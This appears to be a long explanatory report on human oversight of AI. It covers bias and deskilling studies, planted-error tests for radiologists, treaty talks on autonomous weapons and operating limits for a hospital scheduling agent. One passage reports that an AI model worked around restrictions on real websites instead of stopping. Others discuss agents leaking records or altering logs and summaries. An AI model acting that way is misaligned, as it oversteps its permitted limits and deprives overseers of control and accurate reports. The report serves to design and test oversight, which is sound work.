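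Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned the group with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

People followed the generic, discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic AI still changed the outcome. Professionals deciding alone favoured women, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

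These overseers were able and willing to override, but they often did so to follow their own preferences, including a preference among both Germans and Italians for applicants of their own nationality. In interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The payments were only a few euros and the decisions affected nobody's career, so real recruiters might take more care, but they would also face real pressure from their employers. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

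### Loss of skill

Overseers who pass a test in the first month may do worse later if they stop practising. The best-known measurement comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. Researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI routinely. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

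Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to show that the loss lasts. A hospital can detect such a decline only if it measured how well its radiologists read scans before it introduced the tool.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A large trial shows that radiologists can also do better with AI than without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. According to Sánchez, radiologists' reading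 workload fell by 44%.

The AI mainly directed the radiologists' attention. It scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader. A person therefore still read every mammogram, and the women most likely to have cancer got a second reading. In the bleed tool's riskiest arrangement, by contrast, no radiologist reads the cleared scans before they go to the treating doctor.

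The AI also supported detection during the reading. Sánchez suggests AI helps when it points to a specific finding, because a radiologist can check a marked area with little effort. Checking a written diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. This would explain a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

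The Swedish trial compared two complete arrangements, so it cannot show how well radiologists catch the AI's errors. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, which would have shown what the radiologists added, and the researchers did not plant wrong scores to see who noticed. This gap matters because, in Norwegian data, the same AI gave its top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. Under the Swedish rule, the rest would each have gone to a single radiologist, who would also have seen the lower score. Some of those cancers may not have been visible to anyone at the time.

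The trial's results do put an upper limit on the harm such errors could have done. Women in the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, against 1.76 in the other group. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the top of that range is below the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by saying that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, since the data are also compatible with an 18% rise. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

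If effective oversight means less harm, there is good evidence for the Swedish arrangement with this AI in this screening programme. But a hospital that copied it would still not know whether its radiologists would notice if an update made the AI worse. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, whose design makes it easier to separate the AI's contribution from the radiologists'. The AI acted as a third reader, and the two radiologists did not see its results. Examinations that the AI flagged as suspicious went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this triple reading did better than conventional reading.

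### Planting errors

The hospital can test whether its own radiologists catch the bleed tool's mistakes by giving them scans it already knows the tool got wrong. Suppose it pays radiologists to reread all 8,150 cleared scans, at 3 minutes each, because it expects them to catch 60% of the missed bleeds. It collects 50 old scans on which the tool missed a confirmed bleed, some of them from other hospitals or the provider. It puts new dates and invented names on these scans and slips two a week into the list of cleared scans.

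Each week it also adds eight old scans that the tool cleared correctly. Without these, a radiologist who recognised an inserted scan would know that it contained a bleed. After 25 weeks, the radiologists have read 50 scans with planted errors and 200 correctly cleared scans. At 3 minutes each, that takes 12.5 hours, about 3% of the time the review takes in a year. Preparing the scans and analysing the results will probably cost more than reading them.

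The software has to reveal the test as soon as a radiologist reports a planted bleed, before anyone tries to call back a patient who doesn't exist. Staff should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not when. The hospital should also record how long radiologists take to report each planted bleed, because finding a real one two days late may not help the patient.

### What 30 out of 50 means

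Suppose the radiologists catch 30 of the 50 planted errors. That is 60%, as planned, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. Of the 50 bleeds the tool misses in a year, between 14 and 27 would still get past the radiologists, instead of the 20 in the plan. If the hospital had decided beforehand to accept no more than 25, this test would not show that the review works.

The hospital also has to count how often radiologists wrongly override the tool, because a radiologist who suspected a bleed on every scan would catch every planted error. Suppose the radiologists report bleeds on 10 of the 200 harmless scans. The hospital also follows up 100 real scans on which the tool correctly flagged a bleed, and finds that they dismissed two of the flags.

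| What the hospital measures | Result | 95% interval | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 30 of 50 (60%) | 46% to 72% | 14 to 27 of the tool's 50 misses remain |
| Correctly cleared scans wrongly reopened | 10 of 200 (5%) | 3% to 9% | About 220 to 730 needless alarms |
| Correct flags wrongly dismissed | 2 of 100 (2%) | 1% to 7% | About 5 to 67 additional missed bleeds |

The two dismissed flags matter most. If radiologists dismiss 2% of the tool's 950 correct flags, they miss 19 bleeds a year, which cancels most of the benefit of catching 30. At the upper end of the interval they would miss 67, and the hospital would miss more bleeds with the radiologists than if it acted on the tool's answers alone. The hospital should therefore follow up several hundred correct flags, which is easy because the tool produces 950 a year.

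Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell errors from correct outputs from the general readiness to object. The usual measure of that ability is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful override rate),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on the normal curve. A radiologist who catches 60% of planted errors and reopens 5% of harmless scans has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. A colleague who catches 80% but reopens 20% has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. The colleague is more suspicious but slightly worse at telling the scans apart. The hospital may still prefer the colleague, who would miss fewer bleeds.

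The hospital should not rank individual radiologists on so few cases. If five radiologists share the 50 planted errors and one catches six out of ten, that radiologist's interval is about 31% to 83%. Disciplining someone based on such a figure would be unfair and would encourage everyone to raise more alarms during tests.

For each planted error that a radiologist missed, the hospital can ask whether the necessary information was available, whether the radiologist noticed it, and whether they interpreted it correctly. These questions follow from Gaube and colleagues' account of monitoring. If the software displayed only some of the images, the provider has to fix the display. If the radiologist never looked at the right part of the brain, more time or a different layout may help. If the radiologist saw the bleed but mistook it for calcium, they need training.

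### Busy days, night shifts and the stop button

There is little measured evidence on how time pressure affects the number of errors people catch. Faas and colleagues gave people about 15 seconds per exam answer, but they studied how people approached and experienced the task, not how many errors they caught. The hospital therefore has to vary the workload in its own test. Suppose 25 of the 50 planted errors fell on quiet days and 25 on busy days, and the radiologists caught 18 and 12 of them respectively. The catch rate would be 72% on quiet days and 48% on busy days, but the margin of error for the difference is about 26 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The hospital had guessed that the catch rate would fall to 20% if radiologists had only 55 seconds per scan. Planting 50 errors at each pace would be enough to detect a drop from 60% to 20%.

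A test of the stop function should cover the staff's response as well as the button. Late one night, the hospital could have a copy of the tool mark every scan on a practice worklist as clear, including some with obvious bleeds. It would record when the first wrong result appeared, when someone noticed, when someone with authority decided to stop the tool, and when the last screen in the emergency department stopped showing the tool's results. If the button worked in two seconds but the radiologist spent 25 minutes trying to reach the person allowed to press it, the hospital should change who has that authority.

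Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often to repeat such tests, or whether every software update or change of staff requires a new one. Planting two errors a week partly avoids this problem because the test never stops, but it would detect only a large decline. A fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% between one half-year and the next would be just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. After a major update, the hospital should plant more errors for a few weeks. It can also use its radiologists' practice sessions without the tool to check for loss of skill.

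### Evidence that misleads

The most common figure hospitals already have on oversight is how often radiologists override the tool, but good and poor oversight can produce the same rate. A perfect radiologist would override the tool on 9.5% of scans and miss no bleeds. A radiologist who dismissed all 900 false alarms and 50 correct flags, and caught none of the 50 bleeds the tool missed, would have the same override rate but miss 100 bleeds.

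The override rate is a poor measure of how many errors people catch. A low rate may mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking it. A high rate may mean that people are alert or that they are following their own biases, as the recruiters and bankers did in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues. Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a safety indicator but stresses that nobody has validated them. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating.

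A lack of complaints does not show that human control works. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic, meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the model missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses saw one alert at a time and had no way to judge the model's overall performance. Explanations and experience with a system can also make human oversight seem more reliable than it is. Researchers reported in The Parliament Magazine that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

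### Are planted errors like real ones?

One objection is that planted errors differ from real ones. The hospital can plant only the kinds of mistakes it knows about, and these may be easier to see because somebody has already found them. Planting also makes errors more common. About one cleared scan in 58 contains a missed bleed in a test week, compared with about one in 163 in an ordinary week, and people who find something more often may stay more alert. Radiologists who know that tests happen may also read more carefully.

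All of these differences probably make the test too easy, so a bad result is more reliable than a good one. If radiologists catch only 20% of planted errors under favourable conditions, the hospital can be fairly sure that the review isn't working. If they catch 60%, the rate in ordinary work may be lower. Laboratory experiments can instead underestimate how many errors radiologists catch, because participants who know that no patient is at risk may take less care. This is a reason to plant errors in the ordinary worklist instead of inviting radiologists to a test room.

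The hospital can also check the result against real cases. It can trace patients who came back with a bleed after the tool and a radiologist had both cleared them, and have two other radiologists reread a random sample of cleared scans. If the misses found this way include kinds of error that nobody planted, the hospital can add them to the next round of tests.

Some errors are hard to plant. Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once, so a tester often cannot say that a particular hiring recommendation is wrong. Researchers at the University of Washington avoided this problem by studying patterns in people's choices. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, they showed people four equally qualified candidates whose names and affiliations signalled race, along with neutral or biased recommendations. No single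 choice was wrong, but a consistent preference for one race could not be due to qualifications. An employer can test its recruiters the same way with invented applications.

AI agents that carry out long tasks need another kind of test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. A tester would have to plant errors in the intermediate steps, such as opening a file the agent should not open, and record whether the overseer stops the agent before the next step.

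Small organisations may not have the resources for all this. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. That is reasonable for a system whose mistakes are easy to correct. With the bleed tool, however, patient safety depends on how many missed bleeds the radiologists catch, which a checklist cannot measure. Several small hospitals that use the same tool could share a set of planted scans, provided each tests its own staff, because the result depends as much on the rota and the radiologists as on the software.

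## Setting limits in advance for agents and weapons

Some AI systems act too fast, too often or too far away for a person to approve each act. An air defence system may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile, an AI agent may take thousands of small steps overnight, and a drone may lose its radio link. People can still control such systems by setting operating limits in advance, which restrict where, when and for how long a system may act, and what it may act on. They also need a way to stop the system, and tests that show how it behaves within the limits. Governments have debated these measures longest for autonomous weapons, which the EU's AI Act does not cover.

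### Limits on a weapon

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts conducts the talks by consensus, so a single state can block the result. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A drone that searches for radars is therefore autonomous even if an operator told it what kind of radar to look for.

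The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack, as the law of armed conflict requires. It also lists measures that states should take to ensure human judgement and control, such as restricting the types of targets, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out by itself. For example, an army might allow a drone to attack only air defence radars, in one valley, for 15 minutes, and no more than five times. The commander does not choose each radar, but can check the valley for civilians shortly before launch and knows that at most five attacks could go wrong.

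The draft would also restrict autonomous weapons to military objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains why in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A tank or a military radar is a military objective by nature, but a civilian bus is one only while it carries soldiers. If the soldiers get off before the weapon strikes, it hits a civilian bus. A limit to tanks therefore stays correct for longer than a limit to vehicles carrying soldiers.

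Under another measure, the system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person's involvement, including through machine learning during the mission. Otherwise, if the drone found no radars in its valley, it could extend the search to the next valley, where nobody has checked for civilians. The word "significantly" allows small changes, such as flying around a storm, but the draft does not specify which changes count as significant.

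Under the draft, states should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both. A drone that can only shut itself down after 15 minutes will do so even if the enemy jams its radio link, but nobody can call it off if a school bus appears in the tenth minute. A remote stop would allow that but could be jammed, so a careful army would want both.

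Finally, states should train operators, take measures against automation bias, and test the weapons, including in realistic simulations. The tests should cover the conditions in which the weapons are allowed to operate. An army that has tested its drone only in an empty desert by day knows little about how it will behave at dusk in a valley with villages. The army should test the drone in those conditions or not use it there.

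### How much a limit helps

A limit set beforehand depends on a judgement that can go out of date. Suppose the commander has checked that the valley is empty, and that civilian vehicles enter it at random, once every ten hours on average. If λ is the average number of vehicles per hour and t is the length of the mission in hours, the chance that at least one vehicle enters during the mission is

1 − e^(−λt).

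For a 15-minute mission this is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 0.25), or about 2.5%, and for an eight-hour mission it is about 55%. In an area with four times as much traffic, the figure for the short mission would be about 10%. Limits on time and area therefore keep conditions close to those the commander considered. The formula would be badly wrong if the first explosion sent families fleeing along the valley road, because vehicles would no longer arrive at random.

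A limit on the number of engagements reduces the chance of an error and caps how often it can be repeated. If a drone has a 2% chance of hitting the wrong object in each engagement and its errors are independent, it has about a 10% chance of at least one error in five engagements and a 64% chance in fifty. But errors often have a common cause. A drone that mistakes a type of weather station for a radar may attack every station of that type in a valley, and a limit of five engagements would stop it after the fifth.

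By the last week of talks, the chair's text no longer mentioned this limit on the number of engagements. According to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC and several states asked the chair to restore the reference. The ICRC argued that it gave useful, concrete guidance on the scale of an operation and did not merely repeat the other limits.

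### What the final report kept and lost

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The next week its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the report to other diplomats as "a monumental result", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" and blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States. The report still describes what an autonomous weapon is, requires control and human judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law. The table shows the main changes to the December draft.

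| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Became "control and human judgment" |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular the law of armed conflict | Narrowed to the law of armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
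| Manufacture and transfer | States to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply | Chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Permitted targets | Military objects only | Missing from the July draft |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned | Added to the July draft, removed from the final report |

In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained why the paragraph on manufacture and transfer was removed. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. The chair therefore left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision, and Armenia wanted the report to address the risk that such weapons end up in the wrong hands.

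The requirements on predictability and explainability failed partly because nobody had agreed how much of either was enough. A third United Nations transcript records proposals to require weapons to be "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable. Britain pointed out that "traceable" usually means reconstructing how a system produced an output, not finding the person responsible for it. Ukraine considered the standard common sense, since any responsible commander wants a reliable weapon. Without these terms, an official testing a weapon must still establish that people can understand its use and anticipated effects, but has no list of properties to measure.

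It is less clear how much of the measure on mission parameters remains. On the day of adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the paragraph then numbered 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person had already authorised. A week later, France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among the points that were missing or needed more work. It also listed legal reviews of modified weapons. That gap resembles a problem in civilian law, where a provider has to know which software changes are large enough to require a new assessment.

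The UN disarmament office's meeting page lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, alongside two drafts whose paragraphs are numbered differently (UNODA, 2026), so anyone who quotes the rules should check which text they have.

### Why the order of three words mattered

The word "human" seems to apply to both nouns in "human judgement and control", but it applies only to the second in "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to attach "human" to both. Otherwise, a state could argue that software that keeps a drone inside its valley provides the control, and that humans contributed only the decision to launch.

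Israel supported the change because the old phrase suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. It argued that people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain also preferred the new wording. It considered human control only one part of a wider set of controls that includes how a state governs its armed forces and equipment.

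Singapore objected to a related proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It argued that when missiles arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Bangladesh, by contrast, feared that the chair's text, which allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", could make human involvement merely remote or procedural.

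The chair's proposed measures also used the word "can", which the ICRC interpreted to mean that the people using a weapon must be able to limit its operation, but need not do so every time. The ICRC wanted all the measures to be compulsory, with details that vary from case to case, while Canada denied that they were cumulative obligations. If the measures require only the ability to set limits, an army whose drone has a timer might comply even if the operator never sets it.

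The new wording makes it easier to argue for control by indirect means, but the requirement still involves people. Greece accepted the new phrase because the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control, and France said that the final report reaffirms this. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), published in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, overstated the change when it reported in October that the wording on human control had been dropped and the safeguards removed.

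### Is existing law enough?

The dispute over wording reflects a disagreement about whether states need new rules at all. Russia told the other parties that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, because existing law already applies in full. It called human control important for complying with that law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of control. It also expected autonomous weapons to offer large advantages in reducing the harm weapons do.

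Turkey joined the consensus with reservations, according to the United Nations transcript. In its view, the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

The United States praised the new paragraphs on control and human judgment as "critical advances in our collective thinking". It had consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes an earlier session at which the United States argued that the law of armed conflict does not require human control as such. Britain accepted this but replied that control is essential for complying with the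 law, because people have to make informed judgements about a weapon and control its effects.

The ICRC partly agrees with the Americans. It told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. But it wants a binding treaty that goes further than existing law and, in particular, bans autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC can hardly imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

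Austria put its position more broadly: "Humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems." It said the report fell well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. But it accepted the result as a basis for a treaty and warned that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining issues.

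Before the treaty's Review Conference in November, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed negotiations that would produce a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Seven countries wanted a draft a year earlier. The conference agreed to neither proposal. On 21 November, it gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument and postponed deciding whether the instrument will be binding. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms and that Russia raised procedural objections. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

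Until at least 2028, the agreed measures therefore add no binding duties. An army can use them as a checklist, but it still has to comply with the law of armed conflict, whatever form the new instrument takes.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already sets rules for American forces. Its January 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the American position in Geneva, the directive emphasises judgment and lets the appropriate level depend on the circumstances.

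The directive is more specific about what happens at a limit. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The December draft in Geneva contained limits on time and area and a means of deactivation, but did not tie deactivation to reaching those limits. Engineers can build such a rule and test it by running the drone until the fifteenth minute, with a radar in view, and checking that it does not attack.

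The directive also requires realistic testing, clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system, and new tests after changes. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against fast or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they target objects rather than people. The exemption takes account of Singapore's point about seconds, and limiting it to objects reduces the ICRC's main worry.

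A national directive can be more detailed than an international agreement, and is easier to change, because fewer people have to agree on it. The Pentagon can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, and it can rewrite the directive without asking any other country.

### What an AI agent may touch

AI agents need operating limits because they take too many steps for anyone to approve each one. Suppose the hospital with the bleed tool uses an agent to arrange follow-up scans for the 950 patients a year whose bleeds the tool flags. The agent looks up each patient, searches the scanner calendar, moves appointments, orders transport and sends a letter. If this takes 20 steps per patient, the agent takes 19,000 steps a year. A clerk who spent 30 seconds approving each step would need about 158 hours a year, and would soon start approving steps without reading them.

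The agent's permissions determine which data and tools it can use. It needs the patient's address and appointments but not their psychiatric notes, and write access to the calendar for follow-up scans but not to the emergency calendar. The hospital should set these permissions in the calendar and record systems. Telling the agent to leave the emergency calendar alone is a much weaker safeguard, because the agent may misunderstand or disregard the instruction.

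Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read records and send messages to any address can leak a record, which neither permission alone would allow. The hospital could restrict messages to the address in the patient's own file. It should then test the limit by trying to send a message to a different address from the agent's account.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is voluntary government guidance, arranges these measures in a similar order. Organisations should assess and limit risks before deploying an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. The framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

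### Where the agent must ask

In the hospital, the hardest step to undo is moving another patient's appointment to free a slot. By the time anyone notices a mistake, a third patient may have taken the old slot. If the agent needs approval only for this step, and takes it once per patient, the clerk has 950 decisions a year, which take about 63 hours at four minutes each. The clerk spends eight times as long on each decision but less than half as long in total.

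The approval screen should show what the clerk is deciding. A prompt like "Approve calendar update?" gives the clerk almost no information. A better screen would show which patient loses the slot, why that patient needs the scan and how long the delay would be. The hospital can plant a few bad requests, as it does with missed bleeds, to test whether the clerk rejects them.

Some irreversible steps can be made reversible. The hospital could hold every letter for 30 minutes before sending it, so that staff can cancel it. The AI Act's order of measures would put this design change ahead of human review, and it takes nobody's time unless something goes wrong.

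The clerk can approve a whole plan at once, such as a week's changes to the calendar, if the agent then follows it. But if a scanner breaks down on Tuesday and the agent rearranges the rest of the week, the clerk hasn't approved the new schedule. The software should therefore request approval again when the agent departs from the plan in any way that affects a patient. The equivalent military rule is that a weapon may not change its mission parameters without human involvement.

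### Limits on money, time and volume

A cap limits the damage when every other safeguard fails. Suppose a fault makes the agent send wrong letters at ten a minute, and staff need 25 minutes to reach someone with the authority to stop it. Without a delay or a cap, 250 patients would receive a wrong letter. The agent normally sends about three letters a day, so the hospital could cap it at ten a day without disrupting its normal work. At most ten patients would then receive a wrong letter that day, however long staff took to stop the agent.

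The hospital can calculate such a cap for each kind of action from the normal volume and the largest loss it will accept.

| Limit | Setting for the hospital's agent | How the hospital can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Ten a day, each held for 30 minutes | Queue an eleventh letter and check that it stays there |
| Transport | €60 a trip and €600 a day | Request a trip for €61, then eleven trips for €60 |
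| Time | One hour per patient, after which the case goes to a clerk | Give the agent a case with no free slots |
| Appointments moved | One per patient, with approval | Ask for a second change without approval |

The transport limit needs both a per-trip and a daily figure. A limit of €60 a trip alone would not stop an agent from ordering the same taxi a hundred times. If the hospital runs several agents, it should also set a limit on the account they share, because five agents that may each spend €600 a day can spend €3,000 together.

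A low cap can delay some patients' letters on busy days, so someone should receive an alert when the agent reaches the cap. Frequent alerts may mean that the cap is too low, but they may also be the first sign of a fault, so staff should find out which before raising the cap.

### Who decided what

Suppose a patient misses a follow-up scan because the agent gave the slot to someone else. The calendar shows only that the appointment moved. To establish who was responsible, the hospital needs to know who set the rule for which patients could wait, which version of the agent applied it, what the approval screen showed, and who approved the change. If a clerk approved it on a screen that left out the reason for the patient's scan, blaming the clerk would make them a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

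The agent should have its own account. If it used the clerk's login, the log would attribute all 19,000 steps to the clerk. When one agent passes work to another, the log should connect both to the person who assigned the task. The agent must not be able to edit the log, because a record it can change is weak evidence of what it did.

A log of the files an agent opened and the tools it used is better evidence than a summary the agent wrote afterwards, so the summary does not replace the log. If an agent writes that it moved an appointment because the patient's condition was stable, the hospital still has to check whether the agent opened the file that recorded the patient's condition.

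### Stopping halfway

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can also cause harm. If the agent has cancelled a patient's old appointment but not yet booked the new one, stopping it leaves the patient with neither. The provider should have the agent reserve the new slot before it releases the old one. After a stop, the software should give a clerk a list of unfinished cases.

Stopping the agent must also stop everything it has started. Letters may still be queued, and another agent may be doing part of the task. A stop button that only closes the chat window would stop neither. The hospital should therefore withdraw the agent's access to the calendar, the mail system and the transport account at the same time. It can test this by stopping a practice agent after each of the 20 steps in turn and checking the state of the patient's case.

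The October 2026 Next Web article *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* reported that Microsoft's chief executive wanted an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella compared advanced models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised. A company limits what an employee who handles its money can pay without a second signature, rather than relying only on the employee's good character.

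### When the agent works around the limit

Developers can also try to train models to respect limits. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

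The rule about failing addresses a real problem. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

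The report shows that an assessor should not accept an instruction as an operating limit, but it covers only cases that Anthropic found, so it does not show how often agents behave this way. Anthropic responded by removing the access, which works whether or not a model has learned to stop. A code of conduct is still useful because no organisation can foresee every route around its restrictions, and a model that tends to stop and ask will do less damage on the routes nobody blocked.

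The hospital can test for this behaviour by giving its agent a task it cannot complete within the rules. For example, every slot in the follow-up calendar might be full for a month, while the emergency calendar has gaps. The agent passes if it reports that it found no slot, and fails if it books the patient as an emergency, even if the booking would have helped. The hospital should also ensure that staff do not punish the correct answer. If a manager judges the agent only by how many scans it arranges, someone will eventually loosen its limits to improve the figure.

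### Are limits set beforehand really control?

One objection is that someone who sets limits has controlled a range of acts, not the particular act that does the harm. A commander who allows a drone to attack radars in a valley has not decided to attack the one beside a clinic. Under the tracing condition, the commander can be responsible for that attack even if nobody judged it.

The chair of the expert group drew a similar distinction when explaining the report's description of autonomous weapons. Personnel who identify a particular formation as the target have chosen what to hit. If they instead give the weapon a category of targets, it selects what to attack within that category, and the report treats it as autonomous.

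Defenders of advance limits can reply that people have never controlled every effect of a weapon at the last moment. Nobody can call back an artillery shell after firing it, and the ICRC says that the proposed measures reflect existing military practice. Requiring a person to approve each act may also give them little real control. A sailor with three seconds to approve the interception of a missile will almost certainly approve it. The more important decision came earlier, when someone switched on the system in waters with no airliners overhead.

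That reply is convincing when the person who sets the limits could accept the worst act those limits allow. At worst, the hospital's agent could send ten wrong letters and waste €600 on taxis in a day. A manager can decide in advance that this risk is worth taking, and reviewing each letter would add little. The manager cannot accept in advance the risk of moving another patient's scan, which might delay the discovery of a tumour, so the agent has to ask first.

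The worst the drone could do within its limits is attack civilians five times, which no commander could lawfully authorise. The army has to show, using evidence from tests in the same conditions, that such an attack is very unlikely, and keep the mission short enough that the commander's judgement still holds. If it cannot show that an attack on civilians is very unlikely, it should either require a person to approve each target or use a different weapon.

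Whether some acts are permissible depends on facts that arise only at the last moment. A soldier who was a lawful target when the drone took off may have dropped their rifle and raised their hands by the time it arrives. Limits on area, duration or number of engagements cannot account for this change, and defining targets by a category such as "armed men" makes the drone more likely to attack someone who is surrendering. This problem is the best argument for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Because an incoming missile cannot surrender, the argument applies much less to air defence.

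## Assessing the safety frameworks of frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks. A framework names the most severe harms a model might cause and describes what the company will do once a model becomes capable of causing them. Developers publish frameworks because the worst a general-purpose model could do is harder to work out and limit than the worst a hospital's scheduling agent could do. The model inside that agent also writes software, answers questions about chemistry and helps with its developer's own research. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies that had published one.

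The frameworks cover only catastrophic risks, so a hospital cannot use them to judge whether a chatbot can pick out urgent referral letters.

### From a severe risk to a decision

The developer first chooses which risks to track, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the risk becomes serious. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. The threshold is based on what a model can do because developers need to act before the harm occurs.

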